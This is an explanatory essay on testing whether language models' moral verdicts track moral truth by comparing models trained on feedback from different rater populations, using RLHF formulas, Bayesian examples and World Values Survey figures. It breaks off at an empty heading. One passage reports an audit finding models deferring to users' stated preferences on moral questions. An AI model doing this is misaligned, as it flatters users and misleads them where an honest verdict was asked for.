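# Testing whether AI moral judgments track moral truth by comparing models trained on different populations

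## What the test is and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, and its developers then adjust it using people's judgments about which of its replies are better. Such a model will usually answer when asked whether an act is wrong, but nobody can tell from a single answer whether it is right or merely what those people would have approved. One proposed test is to put the same moral questions to models shaped by different populations and see whether their answers agree.

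Corporal punishment of children is a useful first case because populations differ over it and their views have been surveyed. The World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about values, has respondents rate "parents beating children" from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Begum and Kavlu (2023), in *Justification of Parental Violence*, averaged the answers from the survey's seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The average was 1.99 in the United States, 3.87 in Egypt and 6.05 in Nigeria, the highest of any country. The American average was also low in the previous wave, at 1.79 in 2011, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021), an entry in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. The wording matters a good deal, because Begum and Kavlu also report that about two-thirds of American parents agree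 with spanking, so "beating" must suggest something harsher.

Suppose a developer adjusts one model with feedback from Americans and another with feedback from Egyptians, asks both whether corporal punishment of children is justifiable, and gets "no" from both. This agreement doesn't show that something other than opinion produced the verdict, because both populations lean heavily towards "no", the Americans more firmly. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), 960 of 1,200 Egyptian respondents chose 5 or lower on a scale that starts at 1 ("never justifiable"), and 267 of them chose 1. The American average was 1.99, which means that at most a fifth of the American respondents chose a number above 5. Two models that only reported the majority view of their own population would therefore agree, and their agreement would not be evidence about ethics.

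### How raters' judgments get into a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and it picks up whatever moral opinions the writing contains along with the grammar.

The developer then collects judgments from a *rater pool*, the group of people whose feedback shapes the model. Typically each rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one; sometimes raters give scores instead. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It assigns every reply a number $r$, and the usual formula turns the gap between two numbers into a probability:

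$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Fitting means finding the numbers that make the raters' choices most probable. If raters prefer "not justifiable" to "justifiable" by four to one, roughly the Egyptian split, the fitted gap between the two answers is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether the majority was right or wrong, because the formula has no term for correctness.

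Finally the developer optimises the language model against the reward model, pushing it towards replies with high numbers, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where pretraining left it. In the ideal case the probability of a reply $y$ ends up proportional to

$$p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the pretrained model's probability and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a pretrained model that gives either answer equally often. With $\beta = 1$ the finished model answers "not justifiable" four times in five, an exact copy of the pool. With $\beta = 0.25$ the odds become 256 to 1 and the minority's view all but vanishes. The result depends on the text, on the raters' choices and on the developer's setting of $\beta$. Whether "not justifiable" is correct plays no part in it.

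Lu (2026), in the philosophical paper *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and concludes that the ethics of present systems is an extension of their designers' ethics. That seems a fair description, but it does not settle whether the verdicts are right. A model that perfectly predicts its raters is *modelling the raters*, meaning that it gives the verdicts they would approve, whether or not those verdicts are correct. Checking it against its own raters cannot detect this, because a model with real moral insight and a model with none would both score well whenever the raters were right.

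Actual training is messier than the formula, and models can come out of it deferring to whoever is asking. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) examined models' written reasoning on choices about whom to save. It found passages that openly defer to the user's stated preference or treat the user's opinion as authoritative on a moral question. Even without pressure from the user's views, reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 focused on the word "preference" in the prompt and treated the task as low-stakes and subjective. These examples come from stylised prompts, and the paper warns that behaviour in ordinary use may differ. Still, they show why the test needs a *moral verdict*, the model's own answer to whether an act is right, wrong or justifiable, rather than its prediction of what somebody would like to hear.

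### What it would mean to track moral truth

The alternative to modelling the raters is *tracking*, which means giving verdicts that depend on what is morally right, so that they would stay right where the raters are wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws a related distinction, taken from Haas and colleagues, between moral performance, the production of acceptable outputs, and moral competence, the capacity to produce them for the right reasons. Haas and colleagues also describe a "facsimile problem", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as the difficulty of knowing whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Tracking requires less than competence because it concerns only what the verdicts depend on and leaves open whether the model has anything like reasons.

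Philosophers standardly define dependence on the truth as sensitivity. On the definition discussed in Bhogal's *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, a belief is *sensitive* if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. A thermometer reading is sensitive in this sense because the mercury would have stood lower on a colder day. But basic moral truths, if there are any, are usually thought to be necessary, so if killing people for fun is wrong, it is wrong in every possible world. "Had killing for fun been permissible" then describes something impossible, and on the usual account, a conditional that starts from an impossibility is true however it ends. Every true verdict of this basic kind would therefore count as sensitive, even one that a model reached by tossing a coin.

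Reasoning about impossible worlds is a poor way to single out bad moral verdicts, because the same standard would also rule out belief in chairs and most of mathematics. Clarke-Doane's *Debunking Arguments* quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who in 1986 imagined two worlds identical except that only one has an objective morality, and held that the people in both would think and act in exactly the same ways. Likewise, models with the same training text and raters would give the same verdicts in both worlds. But Clarke-Doane points out that we would also still have believed in a chair if atoms in the shape of a chair had failed to compose one.

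The working definition avoids these problems by keeping the moral truth fixed and changing the raters. Suppose a pupil writes that seven times eight is fifty-six. The correct answer could not have been different, but a teacher can easily find out whether the pupil calculated it or copied it by seating the pupil next to someone who writes fifty-four. Raters can also be right or wrong, so there is a real answer to whether a verdict would have stayed right if the raters had been wrong.

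The test also comes close to measuring a second property in the same debate. A belief is *safe* if the believer could not easily have held a false one on that question or a similar one, using the same method. Training on another pool shows directly how easily a model's verdict could have been different. But safety is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Clarke-Doane observes that if evolution was bound to give us our basic moral beliefs, for reasons unrelated to their truth, then we could not easily have had others, and the beliefs would be safe if true. Bhogal thinks we also need an explanation that links belief and truth. If a friend reports fifty heads in a row from a fair coin, we doubt the coin or the friend, because the run is too striking to leave unexplained. A verdict that stays the same across pools also needs explaining, and moral truth is only one possible explanation. A bias common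 to all the pools, or training material common to all the models, would keep the verdict the same just as well.

The test also needs cases where the raters are wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark of morally correct answers, and that researchers would do better to ask what values a system carries and whose they are. Comparing pools of raters partly avoids this problem, because when two pools contradict each other on the same question, at least one is wrong, and researchers don't need to know which. This inference assumes that the question has a single answer that holds for everyone, which moral relativists deny, so the test assumes part of what some people want it to show.

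### The proposal in steps

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose populations whose moral opinions differ, and questions on which they come down on opposite sides. For corporal punishment the American and Nigerian averages look promising; the American and Egyptian ones do not.
2. Write down, before seeing any answers, what each rival explanation of agreement predicts.
3. Train one model on each pool's feedback from the same starting point, or gather existing models that different populations have shaped.
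4. Ask each model for its own verdict and, separately, for its prediction of what its pool would say.
5. Compare the verdicts, counting only the agreement that the pools' own opinions do not already predict.
6. Look for shared training material and shared human bias before treating what is left as evidence about moral truth.

The test checks for *invariance across pools*, which holds when models trained on feedback from different rater pools give the same verdict on the same question. The interesting result would be a model trained on Nigerian feedback that answers "not justifiable" although its raters lean the other way. Even this result could come from the pretraining text, which may be wrong too. If the pretrained model gives odds of 20 to 1 for "not justifiable" and the raters prefer "justifiable" by 3 to 2, the formula above (with $\beta = 1$) gives a finished model with odds of about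 13 to 1 for "not justifiable".

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that agreement bears on moral truth is much older than language models. The philosopher Hassan uses the name Convergence Thesis for the claim that fundamental or intractable moral disagreement would show moral realism to be false. Realism is, roughly, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. A disagreement is fundamental if it would persist among people who are rational, open to evidence and fully informed of the non-moral facts. Hassan lists J. L. Mackie, Bernard Williams and Derek Parfit among those who have argued for the thesis, and Sarah McGrath as someone who denies it. The thesis only concerns what disagreement would show, so inferring truth from agreement needs a separate argument.

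Several recent works apply this idea to AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical ones are, a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial have a decent chance of arriving at the same ones. Lu allows that an AI with a developed capacity for moral reflection might converge with humans on some judgments if universal moral truths exist, but denies that current language models have that capacity. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on Delphi, a system built to learn moral judgment, offers realists a statistical version of the idea. Many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar average out close to the true count, and many moral judgments might likewise average out close to the moral truth. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. If the glass makes the jar look fuller to everyone, the average will be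 too high however many people guess.

*Could we find evidence for moral realism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to the present test. It argues that if AI philosophers built by different methods, or quite different minds, all settled on a claim such as "eating animals is bad", this would be some evidence that the claim is true and that moral truths exist. To the objection that the agreement could come from shared bias, it answers that convergence "just shifts the priors". The size of the shift depends on the probability of agreement if the models are tracking moral truth, divided by the probability of agreement if they are not. If these are 95% and 90%, because the models learned from the same books, the ratio is about 1.06 and the agreement is almost no evidence. With 95% and 20%, the ratio would be 4.75 and the agreement would be substantial evidence. Most of the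 work in the test goes into lowering the second probability.

Readers of the post raised the same weakness. One noted that whoever designs a mind can make it believe any ethical framework, and the author replied that designers can try not to. Another thought the philosophers' arguments would provide the evidence and their agreement would add very little. That is a serious point, though the arguments help only people who can judge them. Rater pools suit the test partly because an experimenter can vary them on purpose, which nobody can yet do with kinds of mind.

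### Why most models start from the same place

The raters and texts used to train most models come disproportionately from some parts of the world. Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who are over-represented in both psychology samples and training text. People with more schooling and better internet access write more of the text that developers collect, and much of it is in English. Raters must be able to read the prompts and follow written instructions, so even those who live outside the West may be applying a Western company's guidelines.

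Studies have measured this lean. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, cite earlier work by Ramezani and Xu, who found that English-language models inferred moral norms more accurately for Western cultures than for others. Fine-tuning on global survey data improved the models' estimates of norms worldwide but worsened their estimates of English norms. In their own comparison with the World Values Survey, Papadopoulou and her colleagues found correlations near zero for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about newer models.

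Agreement between off-the-shelf models is therefore easy to find. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on five classic dilemmas and found that their judgments broadly agreed and shared an emphasis on minimising harm and on fairness. The eight probably learned from much the same writing, and if so, they would have agreed whether or not there is any moral truth.

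## Writing down the rival explanations before testing

Models can agree for reasons other than having been trained on similar text. Suppose a developer trains four models on feedback from four countries, and all four answer that beating children is never justifiable. Before treating this agreement as a sign of moral insight, the developer should list what else could have produced it. Four explanations cover most of the possibilities.

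- Under *tracking*, the verdicts depend on what is morally right, and the models agree because the question has one right answer.
- Under *coincidence*, each model repeats the majority view of its own raters, and four societies that reached their views separately happen to have the same majority. One society might condemn gambling on religious grounds and another because of family debts.
- Under *shared bias*, each model again repeats its raters, but the views match because all four populations make the same mistake. If people everywhere undervalue animals because they eat them, models of four populations will undervalue animals too.
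- Under *common source*, the verdict comes from something the models share apart from their raters, such as pretraining text or the instructions that raters follow. A firm verdict in the pretrained model can outlast mildly contrary raters, and it will then do so in every model built from it.

These explanations can overlap. The pretraining text might be right, and so might an opinion that all four populations hold (whether agreement among human societies is a sign of truth is an old dispute). But a model that only copies a correct opinion still isn't tracking moral truth. So in this test, "shared bias" has to cover any opinion the populations have in common, correct or not, because the models' answers would look the same either way.

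### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much agreement between the models should change our confidence in each explanation. An explanation's probability after agreement is its probability before the test multiplied by the probability of agreement if it holds, divided by the sum of these products for all four explanations.

Start each explanation at 25%, which is a choice to keep the sums simple and not an estimate. Suppose the four models all agree on a yes/no question with probability 0.8 under tracking, shared bias or common source. The figure is below 1 because models make mistakes whatever drives their verdicts. Under coincidence, suppose each society is as likely to end up with "yes" as with "no". The first model can then give either answer, and each of the other three matches it half the time, so the probability of agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. If all four models agree,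 the probability of tracking becomes

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.8}{0.25 \times (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.125)} \approx 0.32$$

Shared bias and common source also rise to 32%, and coincidence falls to 5%. Tracking has gained seven points, all of them from coincidence, so anyone who thought tracking and shared bias equally likely beforehand should still think so.

More agreement of the same sort barely raises the probability that the models track moral truth. If they agree on a second question, it goes from 32% to 33%. After a thousand questions it would still be 33%, because three explanations predict the same answers, so they can only split the probability between them.

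The probability that the models track moral truth is also different from the probability that their verdict is right. Suppose someone starts at 50% on whether beating children is always wrong, and thinks the other three explanations produce right and wrong verdicts equally often. If the models unanimously answer "never justifiable", that person should put the probability that the verdict is right at 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5, or about 66%. Someone who thinks shared human opinion is usually right would go higher, but because they trust people, not because of anything the models did.

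### Which changes would separate the explanations

The calculation depends only on the ratios between the four probabilities of agreement, so a better test lowers the probability under some rival explanations without changing it under tracking. The table again starts each explanation at 25%. Its middle columns give the probability that all the models agree under each explanation, and the last column gives the probability of tracking given that they agree.

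| What the researchers do | Tracking | Coincidence | Shared bias | Common source | Tracking after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on four pools | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Train on eight pools | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Four pools, separate pretraining text | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 42% |
| Four pools, a question that divides them | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 47% |
| Four pools, a dividing question and separate text | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 71% |

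A question that divides the pools improves the test much more than doubling their number. Doubling adds almost nothing, because eight models with overlapping training may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones. If two populations lean towards "yes" and two towards "no", models that repeat their raters' views can agree only by error, and a bias that all four populations share can't explain the split. The remaining 0.1 allows for raters who differ from their compatriots in some way that surveys miss. The 0.2 for a common source when the models train on separate text allows for shared material that nobody has noticed.

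All of these figures are invented, and two of them make the test look stronger than it is. One is the 0.8 probability of agreement for a tracking model, since raters who are wrong will push even a tracking model away from the right answer. If they cut that probability to 0.4, the last row gives 56% instead of 71%. The other is the starting probability of tracking, which matters more. A sceptic who gives tracking 5%, and splits the rest equally among the rival explanations, would end up at 28% after the best test in the table and at 7% after the worst, so a good design could move a sceptic a long way without persuading them.

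Researchers need to write down these probabilities before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is easy to find that one's favourite explanation predicted the result all along. They also need to decide in advance how to turn raw results into "agreement". The philosopher Léna Soler studied how physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searched 290,000 photographs from the Gargamelle detector for signs of a particle interaction. They had to choose an energy below which to discard events, high enough to exclude false events but low enough to keep real ones. At another stage, three lines of argument did not give identical results, and the physicists had to re-describe the results before they matched.

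Anyone comparing models' moral verdicts must decide such things as whether "almost never justifiable" counts as "no". If they decide after reading the answers, their decisions can create agreement between the models.

### Robustness analysis

The table follows a general rule from the philosophy of science, that varying a factor rules out only the explanations that depend on it. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* illustrates this with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jittering in water. Brown first suspected that the cause was peculiar to the plant he was studying, which has unusually large, cylindrical pollen. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled out that idea but not the possibility that a vital force in living matter caused the motion. He then tested powdered minerals, and even a fragment of the Sphinx, and their particles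 also moved, which ruled out a vital force. Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1905 Einstein explained the motion by the agitation of molecules in the fluid, and the physicist Jean Perrin argued that the experiments left no other conclusion.

Collecting feedback from a thousand more countries would give no evidence against an explanation that depends on pretraining text, just as testing pollen from more plants would have given Brown no evidence against the vital-force explanation.

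Schupbach's account is that a new experiment adds something when it is *explanatorily discriminating*, meaning that the favoured hypothesis would explain well why the result appeared again and a surviving rival would explain well why it failed to appear. He measures how well a hypothesis $h$ explains a piece of evidence $e$ with a formula that he developed with Sprenger:

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \text{not } e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \text{not } e)}$$

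The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0 means that the hypothesis is irrelevant to the evidence. In the worked example, tracking has a probability of 32% if the four models agree and 14% if they don't, which gives a score of 0.40. Shared bias and common source have the same score. Coincidence scores −0.85, so it explains disagreement very well and agreement very badly. Agreement among the four models is therefore a good test of tracking against coincidence, but it can't distinguish tracking from shared bias or common source.

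Schupbach also works out how much the favoured hypothesis gains when a rival is eliminated. The gain depends on how plausible the rival was initially and how well it fitted the earlier evidence. After the first agreement in the worked example, tracking and common source each stand at 32% and coincidence at 5%. If a further experiment eliminated common source, and the remaining explanations predicted its result equally well, tracking would rise to 46%. Eliminating coincidence instead would raise it to 33%. This is a reason to spend money on separate training text before more countries.

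#### Independence

An older way of stating the rule relies on independence. Wimsatt, in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), describes robustness analysis in four steps. Researchers examine several independent ways of reaching a result, look for what stays the same, find the conditions under which it does, and explain any failures. He shows that if each of $m$ independent methods goes wrong with probability $p_0$, they all go wrong with probability $p_0^m$. Four methods that each err 30% of the time would all err only 0.8% of the time.

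Four models that are all wrong on a yes/no question also agree with one another, so the researcher needs the probability that the models are wrong given that they agree. This is 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.2401), or about 3%, if neither answer was more likely to be right beforehand.

Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly presume that their methods are independent. Even a possible lack of independence can matter a lot. Suppose there is an even chance that all four models took their answer from one text, and that the text is wrong 30% of the time. The probability that an agreed verdict is wrong then rises from 3%, the figure for independent models, to 25%.

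Schupbach thinks independence is the wrong definition of useful variety. Brown's experiments on different pollens used the same water and much the same conditions, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. They were still worth doing because each ruled out a particular rival explanation. On this view, four models that start from the same pretrained model can be a good test of whether the raters determine the verdict, because only the raters differ, but they cannot test the common-source explanation.

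Models from different companies have the opposite problem, because they may be less varied than they look. Stegenga and Menon, in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that resting on different materials, assumptions or theories does not by itself make evidence independent enough to support a robustness argument. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, rejects an influential defence of inferring truth from agreement between scientific models, because the independence that the defence requires is unfeasible. Even *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply in defence of robustness, concedes that a result is not shown to be true just because several models yield it.

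#### What the tracking explanation has to include

In *Robustness Reexamined* (2025), Harris finds a gap in Schupbach's account when the agreement is between models. Molecules in the water can directly explain why pollen moves, but the fact that an intervention would stop an epidemic cannot by itself explain why epidemiological models predict that it would. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are adequate for the question, and that their adequacy isn't luck.

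The same goes for moral verdicts. Even if beating children is wrong, that explains why a language model answers "wrong" only if the model's answers depend on what is wrong. Someone who is 80% sure that beating children is wrong, but only 10% sure that language models track moral truth, would start the tracking explanation at 10% or less. This is why 25% was generous.

Harris uses the example of a detective questioning people about a murder to show when agreement counts as evidence. In one room, either everybody saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. After hearing the first person, the detective learns nothing from the second. Similarly, when several models inherit a firm verdict from one pretrained model, we learn little from the second model's agreement with the first.

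In another room, exactly one person saw the crime and the rest can only guess. Agreement does help here, even though the detective knows that most of the people are unreliable. Suppose there are four people, and the detective starts out 50% confident that a particular suspect did it. If the guessers answer independently and all four people say "yes" in turn, the probability of guilt rises to 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and finally 100%, because by then the witness must have spoken. Harris points out that Schupbach's account cannot cover this case, since no acceptable explanation has all four people reporting what they saw.

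For the moral test, this would mean that unanimity could be informative even if only one model tracked moral truth and nobody knew which. But the other models would have to be guessing independently, and models that have learned a common opinion aren't doing that.

### Invariance in causal inference

Statisticians face a similar limit when they look for causes. A model built on real causes should predict about as well after someone intervenes on the system, or changes the whole environment, as it did before. A model built on mere correlations can go badly wrong. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) therefore gather data from several settings and keep every model that predicts equally well in all of them. With high probability, the causal model will be among those kept.

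A model that isn't causal may also hold in every setting, so Peters and colleagues need further assumptions to identify the causes. A falling barometer precedes storms in Cardiff, Lisbon and Osaka, for example, but it doesn't cause them. Falling air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storms in all three cities. Sealing the barometer in a box and pumping out some of the air would show this, because the needle would fall and no storm would follow.

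In the moral test, the rater pools correspond to the cities. If moral truth is the same for everyone, a verdict that tracks it should survive a change of pool. But so should a verdict that comes from a text all the models read. Changing the text is the equivalent of the sealed box. The analogy is imperfect because researchers can't vary whether beating children is wrong, as someone studying storms can vary the air pressure, or wait for it to change, and watch what follows. They can only vary everything else that might produce the verdict and see whether the verdict stays the same, so the case for tracking has to come from ruling out the rival explanations.

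### Averaging many judgments

If the Delphi team's argument about marbles in a jar holds, researchers could get closer to the moral truth by collecting more opinions instead of eliminating explanations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* bases the argument on John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed a procedure for ethics that starts from the considered judgments of many people. Delphi learned from 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, most of them made by paid online workers. A moral realist could treat an average of such judgments as an estimate of the moral truth, while an anti-realist could treat it as a first approximation of the material from which people construct morality. The team doesn't take a side between realism and anti-realism, and says that nobody should use Delphi as a moral authority.

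The arithmetic of averages shows what the realist needs. If every guess contains the same error $b$, plus an individual error with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent of everyone else's, the typical error of the average of $n$ guesses is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If the curve of the glass makes everyone overestimate by 100 marbles, and individual guesses scatter around that with a standard deviation of 300, then one guess is typically off by 316. The average of a hundred guesses is typically off by 104, and the average of ten thousand by just over 100. Adding people removes nearly all of the scatter but doesn't reduce the error they share.

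Delphi shows both effects. It matched held-out human judgments about 93% of the time, so it had learned its raters' opinions well, but the team says that it mainly reflects the norms of the 21st-century United States. The team also tested it on statements that applied the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to different groups of people. Its error rate was 1.3% overall but 6.1% on statements about people's socio-economic status, where one would expect a common prejudice to show. The team roughly halved the overall rate by adding about 200,000 judgments, largely on questions about gender, race and other social identities. So the improvement involved deciding which errors to look for, with help from a standard other than the raters' average opinion.

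### The Condorcet jury theorem

Yes/no verdicts can't be averaged the way guesses at marbles can, so the natural substitute is a majority vote. The relevant theorem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes/no question, each is right with the same probability $p$, and their errors are independent once the correct answer is fixed. If $p$ is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, that probability approaches 0.

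If each voter independently has a probability $p$ = 0.6 of being right, a majority is right 65% of the time with 3 voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. With $p$ = 0.4, the figures are 35%, 25% and 2%. When four models agree unanimously, the chance that they are right is 84% if $p$ = 0.6 and 16% if $p$ = 0.4. Agreement is therefore evidence for the verdict if $p$ is above 0.5 and against it if $p$ is below 0.5, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

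Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, doubts that this number is safely above one half on difficult questions. He imagines asking people in the sixteenth century why they believe the sun goes round the earth. One trusts the Church, another has found fault with Copernicus's arguments, and a third has read the ancient astronomer Ptolemy and finds him convincing. All three are wrong, although they formed their beliefs in ways that were respectable by the standards of the time.

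Agreement can sometimes be convincing without any assumption about competence. Hudson adapts an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon in which ten witnesses report the same six-character number plate. With 36 possible characters in each place there are about 2.2 billion plates, so even bad witnesses would be very unlikely to report the same one by luck. On a yes/no moral question, four models answering at random would all agree one time in eight. Asking for a more detailed answer, such as a score from 1 to 10, would make coincidence a much less credible explanation. It wouldn't help rule out the other rivals, as Hudson's next example shows. He supposes that the driver has fitted a trick plate, so that ten witnesses with normal eyesight all report the same false number.

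The theorem's other condition, independence, is harder to meet than it looks. Hudson complains that the usual version, which requires only that votes be independent given the truth, is far too easy to assume. It would let a researcher build up support for a claim by repeating one experiment with slight alterations. By the same reasoning, anyone could retrain a single model a hundred times with trivial changes and count the results as a hundred votes. He reports that Dietrich and Spiekermann, who work on the theorem, address this by holding fixed the voters' common causes as well as the truth. They accept the awkward consequence that large groups can sometimes be less reliable than one person.

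Suppose, for example, that voters' shared upbringing and reading point them towards the truth on 60% of moral questions, where each voter is right 80% of the time. On the other 40%, the same background misleads them, and each is right 40% of the time. A single voter is then right on 64% of questions. Someone who put 0.64 into Condorcet's formula would expect a majority of 101 voters to be right 99.8% of the time. But the majority is almost always right when the shared background helps and almost always wrong when it misleads, so it is right on about 61% of questions. The group does slightly worse than a single voter because, on the misleading questions, majority voting raises the chance of error from 60% to near certainty.

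Hudson also warns against dismissing every agreement that has a common background. People today take it for granted that the earth goes round the sun, as people in the sixteenth century took the opposite for granted, but today's agreement still has value. He thinks it is persuasive because its sources are reliable, and that the number of people who agree adds little. His conclusion that convergence has no special value seems too strong, since agreement raised tracking from 25% to 71% under the best design in the table above. But he is right that reliability needs separate support. Astronomers can get that support by predicting where a planet will be next month and then looking. If LaCroix and Luccioni are right that nobody can build a benchmark of correct moral answers, there is no equivalent check for moral verdicts.

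## Choosing the populations and the moral questions

In the worked example, using a question that divided the raters improved the test far more than doubling the number of pools. Researchers therefore have to choose the questions and the pools together, looking for people who hold opposite opinions on the questions but are otherwise similar. Raters also differ in how well they read English, how they use a rating scale and how carefully they follow instructions, and any of these differences could make two models' judgments differ for reasons unrelated to morality.

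Pools can also be too similar to reveal a shared bias. Churchgoing and secular Americans disagree about abortion but share a language and perhaps a recruitment website, so comparing them would isolate the effect of moral opinion fairly well. But both pools would contain any error common to Americans. Americans and Jordanians have less history in common, so they are less likely to share an error but more likely to differ in ways other than moral opinion. A study with the budget for four pools could take two from each of two countries and compare pools both within and between countries.

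### Asking about particular acts

The survey item on beating children is one of 19 that use the same scale from 1 to 10. The interviewer shows a card and asks whether each action "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The World Values Survey questionnaire numbers the items 177 to 195. They cover

- dishonesty: claiming benefits without being entitled to them, dodging a fare, stealing property, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe;
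- sex, marriage and family: homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage and casual sex;
- death: suicide, euthanasia and the death penalty;
- violence: a man beating his wife, parents beating children, violence against other people, terrorism and political violence.

Interviewers must read the questions exactly as worded and explain that there are no right or wrong answers. That explanation makes sense for an opinion survey, but the test depends on there being right and wrong answers.

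These items suit the test because they ask respondents to judge an act, as the models must. But they are so brief that they are ambiguous. Item 184 is just the word "Abortion", so one respondent may be thinking of a pregnancy that threatens the mother's life and another of one that is merely inconvenient. "Homosexuality" could mean an orientation or conduct.

The table uses unweighted interview counts from the survey's seventh wave, so its figures are not national estimates.

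| Act | Country | Never justifiable (1) | At least sometimes (2 to 10) | 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | Jordan | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Homosexuality | Australia | 11% | 86% | 68% |
| Parents beating children | Cyprus | 82% | 17% | 3% |
| Parents beating children | China | 39% | 61% | 20% |
| Parents beating children | Egypt | 22% | 77% | 20% |
| A man beating his wife | United States | 87% | 12% | 3% |

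On homosexuality, the IHSN entries for Jordan and Australia show majorities on opposite sides wherever a researcher divides the ten-point scale into "yes" and "no". Corporal punishment is harder to classify. In the IHSN entries for Cyprus and Egypt, only a small minority in either country chose a number above 5, so both lean against beating children. But if the question is whether beating children can ever be justified, 77% of the Egyptians say yes and 82% of the Cypriots say no. Whether the two countries disagree therefore depends on where the researcher divides the scale.

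"Is it ever justifiable?" is probably the better question for the models too, since its meaning is clearer than that of "Is it more justifiable than not?" But the exception then has to be described, because someone who allows one smack for a child who runs into traffic and someone who approves of weekly beatings would both answer "yes".

Answers of 5 also need care, because a scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number and many respondents seem to treat 5 as the middle. On beating children, 256 people in Egypt chose 5, compared with 206 who chose 4 and 101 who chose 6. On homosexuality, 225 people in Australia chose 5, compared with 27 who chose 4 and 99 who chose 6. If the Egyptians who chose 5 were undecided, 59% of the sample opposed beating children and 20% accepted it. That is a clear majority, but less lopsided than the four-to-one split that results from counting every 5 as opposition.

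### Questionnaires about moral priorities

The survey items record what people think of an act but not why they think it. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to try to describe the reasons. According to the theory, people everywhere can draw on a small set of moral concerns, and cultures differ in how much weight they give each one. The original questionnaire covered care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in 30 items. For some items, respondents rated how relevant a consideration was to their thinking, such as "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". For others, they rated their agreement with a statement, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed".

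Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, replaced the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire with the MFQ-2. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). A person can hold both concerns, for example by wanting pay to follow merit and also wanting less inequality. Atari and colleagues wrote new items and developed the questionnaire in three studies with 3,360, 3,902 and 1,410 people, covering 25 populations in their own languages. The final version has 36 statements and gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on each of six moral concerns.

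The scores are better for describing pools than for supplying test questions, because a person's high purity score doesn't show whether they would condemn divorce. But if two pools give the same verdict, and one cares mostly about purity and the other mostly about harm, they probably reached it by different routes, so a single shared prejudice is less likely to explain their agreement.

The weight people give to loyalty and purity varies most in these data. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports, from the 25-population data, that WEIRD nations endorse these two concerns least and that they matter substantially more in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. Atari and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which participants from South, East and Southeast Asia also gave loyalty and purity more weight than Westerners did, while the groups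 were nearly equal on care, fairness and authority. Even the gaps on loyalty and purity were small, but all the participants had answered in English on one academic website, so they were probably more alike than the general populations of their countries.

Similar concerns can still produce opposite verdicts. Atari and colleagues cite research from 1987 on Brahmins in India, who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Western respondents saw nothing wrong with it. The Brahmins based their judgment on a belief that death causes pollution, so both groups may have agreed that a son should respect his father but disagreed about what respect involves or what death does. If so, the disagreement isn't fundamental in Hassan's sense, because it might disappear if everyone accepted the same facts. A question like this would divide the pools,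 but it would test the models' beliefs about pollution as much as their moral views.

### The Moral Machine

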